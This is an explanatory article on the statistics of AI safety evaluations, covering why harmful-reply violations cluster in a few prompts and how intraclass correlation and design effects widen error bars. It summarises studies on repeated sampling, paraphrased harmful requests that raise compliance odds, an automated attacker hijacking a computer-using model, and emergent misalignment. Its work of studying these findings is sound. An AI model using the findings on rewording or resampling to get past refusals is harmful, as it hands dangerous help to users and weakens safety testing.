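# Clustering and overdispersion of AI violations across prompts and repeated samples

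## What a violation rate is and how it is measured

Developers and outside researchers test large language models for safety by sending them many requests and counting the replies that break a rule. The violation rate is the share of replies that break a rule. Violations often cluster, which means that a few requests produce nearly all of them and the other requests produce none, no matter how often the tester repeats them. This clustering makes the counts overdispersed, so the number of violations varies more from request to request than it would if every request carried the same risk.

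If ten requests account for all the violations in a test with 25,000 replies, the result depends heavily on which requests were in the test, so it is less precise than it looks. A laboratory that overlooks this can report that a new model is safer than the old one when the two behave alike. Survey researchers and social scientists have long dealt with the same problem, but language-model testers came to it late. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that the field had largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing experiments.

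### From prompts to a number

A test of this kind starts with a list of prompts, the texts given to the model. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore yield a refusal on one run and usable instructions on another. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

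Each reply is one sample. A judge reads it and marks it 1 if it breaks the stated rule and 0 if it does not. The judge can be a person, but at this scale it is usually another language model. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure models. The measured violation rate is the average of all the marks.

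In an unusually large example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0 for each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They did this with five models, so each produced about 3.1 million replies. A model trained as a judge gave each reply one of five scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

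Most tests are far smaller and spread their samples differently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature, for 70,080 replies in total. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 225 prompts in its main comparison but sampled each one 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

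One reply is a poor guide to what a prompt can produce, so it is worth taking more than one sample per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Angell and colleagues tested, gave a harmful greedy reply to 1.6% of the requests, but across 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

Each prompt i has its own per-prompt violation probability, p_i, which is the chance that one sample from it is a violation when the model and sampling settings are held fixed. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) describes the equivalent quantity for ordinary test questions as the average score the model would get if it were asked the same question an infinite number of times. Testers can only estimate p_i. If 15 of 50 samples are violations, the estimate is 0.3, but the true value may be somewhat higher or lower.

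The violation rate, p, is the average of the p_i over a stated set of prompts, or over a larger population that the prompts represent. When every prompt gets the same number of samples, averaging within each prompt first and pooling all the samples give the same estimate but very different error bars. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute, averages within prompts by default. Its manual page, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, uses "sample" for a prompt and "epoch" for a repeat run, which may confuse readers who think of a sample as one output.

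### What the number depends on

A violation rate depends on the settings, the prompts and the judge as well as the model, so it can change even when the model's weights stay the same.

In a calibration run on a fixed set of prompts, Broadwater found that the failure rate rose with temperature, from about 5.5% of samples at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The pooled rate at temperature 0 cannot show whether the model behaved erratically, because the same rate would result if about one prompt in eighteen failed every time and the rest never did. Broadwater nonetheless takes these failures as evidence that erratic unsafe behaviour is not confined to high temperatures. Greedy decoding, which is used at temperature 0, should give the same reply on every run, and *The Instability of Safety* notes that any remaining variation may come from rounding in GPU arithmetic.

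A violation rate depends just as much on the judge that grades the replies. Anthropic publishes harmless-response rates in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its model releases. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), the model had a harmless rate of 94.67% (±0.73 points), which is a violation rate of 5.33%. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly. Many of the flagged replies actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, and a more lenient grader would have passed some of them.

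The same card contains a small example of clustering. Claude Opus 5, the previous release, had a harmless rate of 96.34%, so the newer model scored almost two points lower. Most of that gap came from a single policy area, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The two averages alone do not show whether the decline was concentrated in a few areas or spread across all of them.

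### The binomial standard error

Suppose a test has n samples in all and finds a violation rate p. The textbook measure of uncertainty is the binomial standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A single sample is 1 if it is a violation, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). If the samples are independent, the variance of the sum of n samples is the sum of their variances, np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n gives the estimated violation rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n). If n is large enough for the normal approximation to hold, the estimate will be within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

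The formula assumes that every sample has the same chance p of being a violation and that the samples are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about another. The middle step of the derivation requires independence because the variance of a sum generally includes a covariance for every pair of samples, and those terms can be left out only when they are zero.

For some tests, the correlations between results are zero. If a tester draws each prompt at random from a large population and samples it once, the binomial formula is correct, even if some prompts are a thousand times riskier than others. Nobody knows before the draw which kind of prompt will come up, so each sample has the same overall chance p of being a violation, and the result for one prompt does not affect the next. The formula no longer holds when the tester takes repeated samples from the same prompt.

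### Two coins

Repeated samples from a fixed prompt are independent of one another, but across a set of prompts with different violation rates, samples from the same prompt are correlated because they share that prompt's rate.

A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. Somebody draws a coin, without knowing which, and tosses it twice. The chance of heads on the first toss is one half. If that toss comes up heads, the probability that the coin is the heads-heavy one rises to 0.9, and the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

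The first toss doesn't affect the second. It only changes the tosser's knowledge of which coin it is. If the tosser already knows it is the heads-heavy coin, the first toss doesn't help predict the second, and the chance of heads on the second stays at 0.9.

Each prompt is like a coin with its own probability of producing a violation, p_i. For a given prompt, the samples are independent as long as each one starts from a fresh conversation with the same model and settings. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Broadwater assumes it when modelling each reply as an independent trial for a fixed model, prompt and temperature. The assumption is sound for ordinary repeated sampling, but it would fail for an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last.

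Across a set of prompts with different probabilities, the picture changes. The first sample tells the tester something about the prompt and therefore something about the second sample. This is marginal correlation, "marginal" because it averages over the prompts that might have come up. Its size follows from a short calculation. Two samples from prompt i are both violations with probability p_i². Averaged over prompts, that is E[p_i²]. If the two samples were independent in the marginal sense too, it would be p². The covariance is the difference:

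Cov = E[p_i²] − p² = Var(p_i)

The covariance between two samples of the same prompt equals the variance of the violation probabilities across prompts. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every prompt has the same probability. Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the intraclass correlation, the usual measure of how strongly samples cluster.

The average does not show this variance. The US standards institute NIST, in *New Report* (2026), describes two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies, on which a set of models scored about 83% on average. On the table task, results varied less between attempts at the same question and more between questions than on the fallacy task. A second attempt at a table question would therefore have given the evaluator less new information than a second attempt at a fallacy question. These scores measure correct answers, but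 the same arithmetic applies to violations.

Broadwater pools the samples from all prompts and calls the differences between temperatures "statistically stable given the large number of samples per configuration". This may well be right for the prompts in that test. A claim about other prompts would also have to account for the number of prompts, because more samples of the same prompts reveal little about untested ones. Miller warns more generally that a standard error is inconsistent if it pools several answers to each question as though they were all independent draws, meaning that it does not settle on the correct value however much data the tester collects.

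Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. Miller gives the example of a true/false test in which the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so repeated samples add no information. The randomness within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

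### A test with 25,000 samples

In a hypothetical test, a laboratory draws 500 prompts at random from a large population of harmful requests and samples 50 responses to each at a fixed temperature, for a total of 25,000 responses. The judge makes no mistakes. Unknown to the laboratory, 2% of the prompts in the population are risky. The model violates with probability 0.3 each time it responds to a risky prompt, and it never violates on the other 98%. The violation rate is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

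The laboratory should expect about 10 of its 500 prompts to be risky. Each of these will produce about 15 violations in 50 samples, for a total of about 150, and the other 490 or so prompts will produce none. The chance that all 50 samples from a risky prompt are clean is about two in a hundred million, so the laboratory will almost certainly detect every risky prompt.

Real results can roughly resemble this simplified example with only two kinds of prompt. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in one scenario. The comparison is loose because the attacker had tuned its attempts to those scenarios instead of repeating one fixed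 prompt.

In the invented test, samples from the same prompt are strongly correlated. A prompt drawn from the population has a 0.6% chance of giving a violation on its first sample. If that sample is a violation, the prompt must be one of the risky ones, so the chance of a violation on the second sample is 30%, fifty times as high. If the first sample is clean, the chance on the second falls only slightly, to 0.42%.

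The binomial formula does not account for any of this. With p = 0.006 and n = 25,000, it gives a standard error of 0.049 percentage points and a 95% range from about 0.50% to 0.70%. But a random draw of 500 prompts will not always contain exactly ten risky ones, and seven or thirteen would not be unusual. The laboratory would expect about 105 violations (0.42%) with seven risky prompts and 195 (0.78%) with thirteen. Both rates lie outside the 95% range, even though the model is the same. The laboratory should therefore be less sure of its 0.6% than the formula implies, and if the next model scores 0.8% on 500 fresh prompts, the difference could come from the choice of prompts.

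## How violations are spread across prompts

In the invented test, each prompt had a violation probability of either 0 or 0.3. In real models these probabilities take many values, some so small that a tester would need thousands of samples to tell them from zero. The amount of clustering depends on how the values are distributed. A few recent studies sampled prompts often enough to roughly estimate this distribution.

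### Ten thousand samples per prompt

Angell and colleagues drew more samples per prompt than the other studies did. They found the gap between one greedy reply and 10,000 samples, already described for Llama-3.1-8B, in all five models they tested.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
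| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to five of the 313 requests and Olmo-3-7B to one. With 10,000 samples per request, the counts rose to about 232 and 56. The remaining requests, roughly a quarter for Llama and four-fifths for Olmo, never produced a harmful reply, but their probability of producing one need not be zero. A request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply per sample would produce none in 10,000 samples about 90% of the time.

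Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with at least one harmful reply climbed steadily with the number of samples, which means that the probability of a harmful reply varies across requests by several orders of magnitude. If every request had the same probability, the share would climb steeply over a narrow range of sample sizes. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, about 10% of requests would show a harmful reply within 100 samples, 63% within 1,000 and practically all within 10,000.

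The models also differ in how the probability of a harmful reply varies across requests. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples this reversed. Llama must have more requests with very small probabilities, and Qwen more with moderate ones. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how many times the tester repeats each request.

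The number of requests that ever fail is a poor measure of the violation rate, because most of those requests add little to it. Suppose the five requests with harmful greedy replies from Llama-3.1-8B each have a 0.5 probability of failing, and the other 227 that failed at some point each have a probability of 1 in 1,000. Sampling one reply to each request would then produce an average of 2.5 violations from the five and 0.23 from the 227.

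The count is also very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.35 of every 10,000 harmless replies, 74% of requests would have at least one reply flagged as harmful, even for a model that never gave a harmful reply. But a judge that errs equally often on both models cannot account for Llama's 74%, because a false-alarm rate above about 2 in 100,000 would have pushed Olmo past 17.9%. The judge might still err more often on one model's style of reply than on another's.

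### The same request in different words

A per-prompt probability applies only to the prompt's exact wording, and small changes in wording can change it a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 ordinary ways, much as different users might phrase the same question. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each rewrite with a rare-event method that needs far fewer samples than brute force.

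For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of answering harmfully was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite. Phi-4's estimate rose from about 1 in a million to 19%, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. A request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender was less likely to get a harmful answer, but Phi-4's estimate still rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

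These examples show the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical rewrite changes the probability less. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, but when the researchers sampled the riskiest rewrites directly, harmful replies turned up about as often as the estimates predicted. Nobody could check the smallest estimates for the original wordings this way, because confirming a probability of 5 in a trillion would take trillions of replies. It is safer to treat those estimates as "very small" than to rely on the exact ratios.

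Even so, the choice of wording adds randomness. Two teams could test the same 300 topics, phrase each one sensibly, and end up with different sets of risky prompts.

### Replies that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* uses more prompts (876, from two public collections of harmful requests) but only 20 replies per prompt from each model, spread over four temperatures. The models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

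Most prompts got the same label all 20 times, usually a refusal. The share whose label changed at least once was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B and between 26% and 28% for the other three models. Many of these changes were only between refusal and partial help. The average share of prompts with changing labels drops from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as a refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

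The study found at least one full compliance in 454 of its 3,504 pairs of prompt and model (876 prompts times four models). In the other 87%, the model never fully complied in 20 tries. With partial help counted as refusal, the model complied on some tries and refused on others in 11.4% of pairs, or about 400. If both counts use the same labels, the model complied every time in the remaining 50 or so of the 454. Among the 454, the median number of tries needed for a first compliance was two, which corresponds to a compliance rate of about one half. So prompts that produced any compliance in this small sample often produced a lot. Most prompts with a compliance probability well below 1 in 20 would have been counted in the 87%.

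The risky prompts have a common subject, copyrighted material. The study sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword. The models complied 45.9% of the time with the 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material, and 89.3% of these prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. The unstable share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation, and zero for self-harm, which had only 15 prompts.

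Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9% of its replies, as judged by a larger Llama model. That is equivalent to complying every time with about 51.7 of the 876 prompts. Compliance with the copyright prompts is equivalent to 51.4 prompts. If the two figures describe the same run, the 112 copyright prompts account for about 99% of all compliance.

However, the study does not name the model or judge behind the copyright figures, so nobody can confirm the match from the published numbers. The unstable prompts in copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to about 132, but the Llama run had only 125, so the figures fit only if some prompts belong to two categories. A 99% share would also mean that the other 764 prompts together produced less compliance than one fully compliant prompt, yet one request for harmful instructions in the study got eight compliant replies out of 20. Copyright clearly supplied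 a disproportionate share, but 99% is probably too high.

Part of the instability comes from the judges. The main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature and could label the same text differently each time. It gave mixed labels to nine of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical replies at temperature 0, and to one of 643 such prompts for Llama. Claude also found nearly 50% more compliance in these two models' replies than the Llama judge did (2,915 cases against 1,955). When the analysis kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That filter may remove some real variation in borderline replies along with the noise, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 17.5%.

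### A hundred samples at temperature 0

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compares four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. The models are GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. At temperature 0, each model answered every prompt 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies per model.

Gemma failed in 19.5% of replies and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8%, but these failures include replies that most people would not call violations. The judge marked only 5.4% of Gemma's replies as harmful. Another 14.1% gave no harmful help but lacked an explicit refusal. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent text (6.1% of its replies), and only 1.3% of its replies were harmful. Gemma fails between 2.5 and 11 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on which labels count as failures.

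Broadwater presents the distribution of failures only in charts. Failure rates vary widely between risk categories, and no model has a low rate in all 18. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures is smaller with 100 samples per prompt than with three. That would suggest some prompts produce failures only occasionally, even at temperature 0.

The two runs in that comparison must have differed in something besides the number of samples, possibly the grading, and this difference may also explain some of the newly failing prompts. Broadwater's scoring scale gives a safe reply one point, a missing refusal half a point, and a harmful or incoherent reply nothing. On this scale Gemma's 9,000 replies average 0.876, but its published score, from three samples per prompt (270 replies), is 0.978. More samples from the same prompts at the same temperature should make the average more precise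 without pushing it up or down, and chance would rarely shift an average of 270 replies by more than about 0.03.

### Prompts that several models fail

Different models tend to fail on some of the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and collected one reply per model to each prompt. A judge rated 1,535 of the 41,944 replies (3.66%) as harmful, and all of the harmful replies came from 509 prompts.

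Some concentration was inevitable because nearly half the prompts were harmless. But if the harmful replies had been spread randomly across the roughly 3,200 prompts labeled malicious, about 1,250 prompts would have received at least one. Fewer than half that many did, and on average three models failed on each of them.

The overlap between models is far from complete. Only 18 prompts produced harmful replies from all seven models, and 159 did so from exactly one. Another 43 produced them from all three Gemma models and none of the others, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to shared training data and methods. So a prompt's risk depends partly on the prompt itself and partly on the model family. Because the study collected only one reply per model, it can't distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful reply nine times in ten from one that does so one time in twenty.

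### Frontier models and retrained models

All these measurements come from small or older models, so they may not hold for the largest current ones. *The Instability of Safety* leaves open whether models of 70 billion parameters or more behave the same way. Violations show signs of concentration in frontier systems too. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, for example, all the successful attempts came from a single scenario out of 14. But that was one test against an adaptive attacker, so it is weak evidence of how violations are spread across ordinary prompts.

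The same issue arises, with far fewer prompts, in research on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on one narrow task starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, observe that most studies measure it with at most fifty questions, and sometimes fewer than ten, which makes the rates sensitive to the choice of questions.

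*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports 150 replies to each of eight questions. One model gave 918 coherent replies, of which 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. A second model had 47 out of 1,039. The first model's 54 misaligned replies could be spread evenly, with about seven from each question, or nearly all could come from one question. The pooled rate would be the same either way, but the model would be misbehaving much more broadly in the first case.

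There is some evidence that violations are spread unevenly across prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) took 50 or 100 replies to each question and had a judge score them for harmlessness. Scores ranged from 73 on the worst questions to 99 on the best. These aren't violation rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages above. A score of 73 might come from mildly harmful replies throughout or from a few very harmful ones.

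Domingues and colleagues propose a much larger test, with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and ten replies to each open-ended prompt. They drop any kind with fewer than 100 usable items left. Across eight models and 13 training sets, they find that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A broader set of questions makes the result depend less on any one question, though it doesn't remove clustering.

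### Why a few prompts carry most of the risk

The copyright result points to unclear rules as one cause. Nearly everyone who trains a model agrees that it should refuse to help build a bomb, but whether it may quote a page of a novel is harder to settle, and training examples may well conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested five OpenAI models against the company's published rules. Frequent rule violations were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where models disagreed strongly with one another. In many of these scenarios, two principles in the rules directly conflicted.

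Unclear rules also make violations harder to judge consistently. In the same study, three frontier models that graded replies against the rules reached only moderate agreement, partly because they interpreted the wording differently. Disagreement about what counts as a violation will therefore account for some of the results that appear to fall between "always refuses" and "always complies". A laboratory that decided copyright wasn't its concern could remove a large part of its measured violations without changing the model.

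A prompt's wording also matters, apart from its topic. In *The Instability of Safety*, prompts with obviously alarming words got steadier replies and prompts of several sentences got less steady ones, though both correlations are weak (0.18 and −0.21). Given one stable and one unstable prompt, a simple classifier that used only surface features, such as word length and punctuation, identified the unstable one 73% of the time. Topic may explain some of that success, since copyright requests probably have a recognisable style.

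Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it read a question, before the narrow training, and used that activity to predict the harmlessness score after the training. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Some questions were evidently riskier from the start. The training data also mattered, since different data produced different patterns on the same questions.

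Small differences between prompts can have large effects partly because a language model turns internal scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding a fixed amount to a score multiplies the odds. If the choice between refusing and complying came down to one score, adding 7 to it would multiply the odds of compliance by about 1,100. That could raise the probability of compliance from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, or from 0.5 to 0.999.

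A low temperature then pushes the probabilities of compliance apart, toward 0% and 100%. Sampling divides the scores by the temperature before the exponential step, so for a single choice between two options, odds of r at temperature 1 become r^(1/T) at temperature T. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 for refusal at temperature 1, a 20% chance of compliance. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1 and the chance falls to about 6%. At 0.25 they are 256 to 1 and it falls to 0.4%. If the odds are instead 4 to 1 for compliance, the chance of compliance rises from 80% to 94% and then 99.6%.

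A full reply involves hundreds of choices, but the early ones may largely determine whether it is harmful. Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful replies. Given only the first 30% of a reply, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance on the study's main measure. Treating a reply as a single choice is therefore a reasonable rough approximation.

The run-to-run results also fit the idea that low temperature concentrates violations in certain prompts, though not equally well for every model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose labels changed across five seeds fell from 23.6% at temperature 1 to 5.1% at temperature 0. For Qwen3-8B, it fell only from 18.4% to 12.0%. Low temperature amplifies existing differences between prompts but can't be their original source, because Angell and colleagues found probabilities many orders of magnitude apart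 at temperature 1.

### A mass near zero, a long tail and a few high values

Together, the studies suggest that for any given model, most prompts have a violation probability at or near zero, a long tail of prompts has higher probabilities, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and a small group fails at least half the time. With 20 samples per prompt, a study can clearly identify the small group, but most prompts in the tail will appear to have a probability of zero. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the tail becomes detectable, though no feasible number of samples can distinguish a true zero from 1 in a billion. A beta distribution with most of its weight near zero can have roughly this shape.

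The share of prompts with a violation rate near zero varies widely. Llama-3.2-1B gave at least one harmful reply to almost every request, so it had few prompts near zero and more in the tail. The figures above from Angell and colleagues and from *The Instability of Safety* come entirely from harmful requests, and everyday traffic would presumably have a much larger share of prompts near zero.

The tail matters for a model that answers billions of requests, because rare failures will happen at that scale. The correlation between samples, however, comes almost entirely from the high values, because it depends on the squares of the probabilities. One prompt with a probability of 0.5 adds as much to the average of p_i² as 250,000 prompts with a probability of 0.001.

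## Why repeated samples of one prompt carry less information

The laboratory in the invented test took 25,000 samples but drew only 500 prompts. The precision of its 0.6% estimate depends on both numbers, and splitting the variance into two parts shows how much each one matters.

### Two sources of variance

Suppose a tester draws K prompts at random from a large population and takes m samples from each, for n = Km samples in total. The estimated violation rate, p̂, is the average of the K prompts' observed violation rates. Both the choice of prompts and the model's replies to them add random variation to p̂.

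The law of total variance separates the two. When a quantity depends on an earlier random draw, its total variance is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance. Here the earlier draw is the prompt. Given prompt i, the average of its m samples has mean p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m, by the same steps that gave the binomial formula. Across prompts, the conditional mean has variance Var(p_i), and the conditional variance averages E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/m. The sum of these is the variance of one prompt's average. The tester draws the prompts independently, so averaging over K of them divides the sum by K:

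Var(p̂) = Var(p_i)/K + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(Km)

The variance of an estimated violation rate is the between-prompt variance divided by the number of prompts, plus the within-prompt variance divided by the total number of samples. Taking more samples from the same prompts shrinks only the second term. Miller therefore advises repeating each prompt until the second term is much smaller than the first, after which more repeats barely reduce the total variance.

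Papers use different names for the two parts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "data variance" for the part that comes from the questions and "prediction variance" for the part that comes from the model's sampling. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for the same split.

### Intraclass correlation and design effect

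The between-prompt variance is E[p_i²] − p², and the within-prompt variance is p − E[p_i²]. They add up to p − p², or p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single sample from a randomly drawn prompt. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-prompt share of that total:

ρ = Var(p_i) / ( p(1 − p) )

ρ is 0 when every prompt has the same violation probability and 1 when every prompt either always or never produces a violation. For outcomes that can only be 0 or 1, ρ also equals the probability of a violation when another sample from the same prompt was a violation, minus the probability when the other sample was clean. In the invented test these probabilities were 30% and 0.42%, so ρ is about 0.296.

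Writing the two variances as ρp(1 − p) and (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) and putting them back into the formula gives

Var(p̂) = p(1 − p)/n × ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

The first factor is the binomial variance. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies it. Dividing the number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally precise:

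n_eff = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same factor by counting pairs. The variance of the number of violations among m samples of one prompt is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times the variance of a single sample. With 50 samples there are 50 variances and 2,450 covariances, so even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the variance of the total.

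As m grows, the effective sample size levels off at K/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, 100 prompts are worth at most about 333 independent samples, no matter how many samples the tester takes from each. Miller's example of a true/false test, with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, has a ρ of one third. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, six cut it by five ninths, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

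With one sample per prompt, the design effect is 1, however correlated responses to the same prompt are. Latif, Dailey and colleagues took one response per prompt when they audited open models for unsafe replies in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), so repeated sampling can't have made their binomial intervals too narrow.

The design effect comes from survey research. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who described it in 1965. Interviewers save travel by visiting several households in one neighbourhood, but neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth household on a street adds less information than the first on a new street. Toxicologists have the same problem with litters, because pups from one mother tend to react alike to a chemical,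 and medical researchers have it when they assign whole clinics to a treatment.

The formula works for any grouping, including groups of related prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1 within groups, the design effect is 3.4, so the test is as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts.

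### Rare violations can be strongly correlated

It is tempting to assume that when violations are rare, the correlation between samples must be small too. A population with only two kinds of prompt shows why this is wrong. Suppose a fraction f of prompts produces a violation with probability q each time, and the rest never do. Then

- the violation rate is p = fq
- the average of p_i² is fq²
- the between-prompt variance is fq² − f²q² = fq²(1 − f)

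Dividing by p(1 − p) = fq(1 − fq) gives

ρ = q(1 − f) / (1 − fq)

When f is small, both brackets are close to 1, so ρ is close to q, the rate at which a risky prompt produces violations. The correlation then hardly depends on how common risky prompts are. If only one prompt in 5,000 were risky and q stayed at 0.3, the violation rate would be 0.006% and the correlation would still be 0.3.

The same overall violation rate is also compatible with almost any correlation between samples of the same prompt. Each population below has a violation rate of 0.6%, and each test takes 50 samples from each of 500 prompts.

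| Population of prompts | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts fail 0.6% of the time | 0 | 1 | 25,000 | 0.049 |
| 60% of prompts fail 1% of the time | 0.004 | 1.2 | 20,900 | 0.053 |
| 2% of prompts fail 30% of the time | 0.296 | 15.5 | 1,610 | 0.19 |
| 0.6% of prompts always fail | 1 | 50 | 500 | 0.35 |

The 49 extra samples per prompt add no information about the rate in the last row, but in the second row they add nearly as much as the same number of samples from new prompts would.

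In the earlier illustration based on Llama-3.1-8B, five requests failed half the time and 227 failed once in 1,000 tries. The correlation across all 313 requests would be about 0.45, since the 227 low-probability requests pull it only slightly below 0.5. If the 313 requests were a random draw from a larger population, the 3.13 million replies would carry about as much information as 690 independent ones.

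To tell which row of the table applies, readers need the number of violations for each prompt, which published results often omit. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful output for four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Treating the prompt as the unit gives a valid 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce harm. But users receive individual responses, and these figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response, the total was between four and 20 out of 1,640, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card says that one of the prompts produced harmful output in about half of its samples, which suggests a high correlation between responses to the same prompt.

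### The interval for the invented test

In the laboratory's 25,000 samples, the correlation between samples of the same prompt is 0.296, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.296 = 15.5. The samples carry about as much information as 1,610 independent ones, or roughly three per prompt. The standard error is 0.049 × √15.5 = 0.19 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.22% to 0.98%. The binomial formula, which assumes independent samples, gave 0.50% to 0.70%.

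Most of this uncertainty comes from how many risky prompts the laboratory drew. Among 500 random prompts, the number of risky ones averages 10, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 3.1. Each risky prompt adds 0.3/500, or 0.06 percentage points, to the expected result. Variation in the number of risky prompts therefore contributes a standard error of 0.188 points, while the randomness of the replies contributes only 0.041. Variances add, so the total standard error is √(0.188² + 0.041²) = 0.192 points, and the selection of prompts accounts for about 95% of the variance.

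More samples from the same prompts would barely help. Taking 1,000 per prompt would require half a million replies and reduce the standard error from 0.192 to 0.188 points. Samples from these prompts can never be worth more than about 1,690 independent samples (K/ρ), and the laboratory's current samples are already equivalent to 1,610. Ten samples per prompt would have been equivalent to about 1,370.

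Even the corrected interval is approximate. It is symmetric around 0.6% because it uses a normal approximation, which is rough when the result depends on about ten risky prompts.

### When the prompts are the whole question

A laboratory might care only about the 500 prompts it has, for instance because it runs the same list on every new model. The choice of prompts is then not random, so only the within-prompt term remains. The standard error is 0.041 percentage points and the interval is 0.52% to 0.68%, slightly narrower than the binomial one. The binomial formula overstates the uncertainty here because it treats consistent differences between prompts as random variation in the replies.

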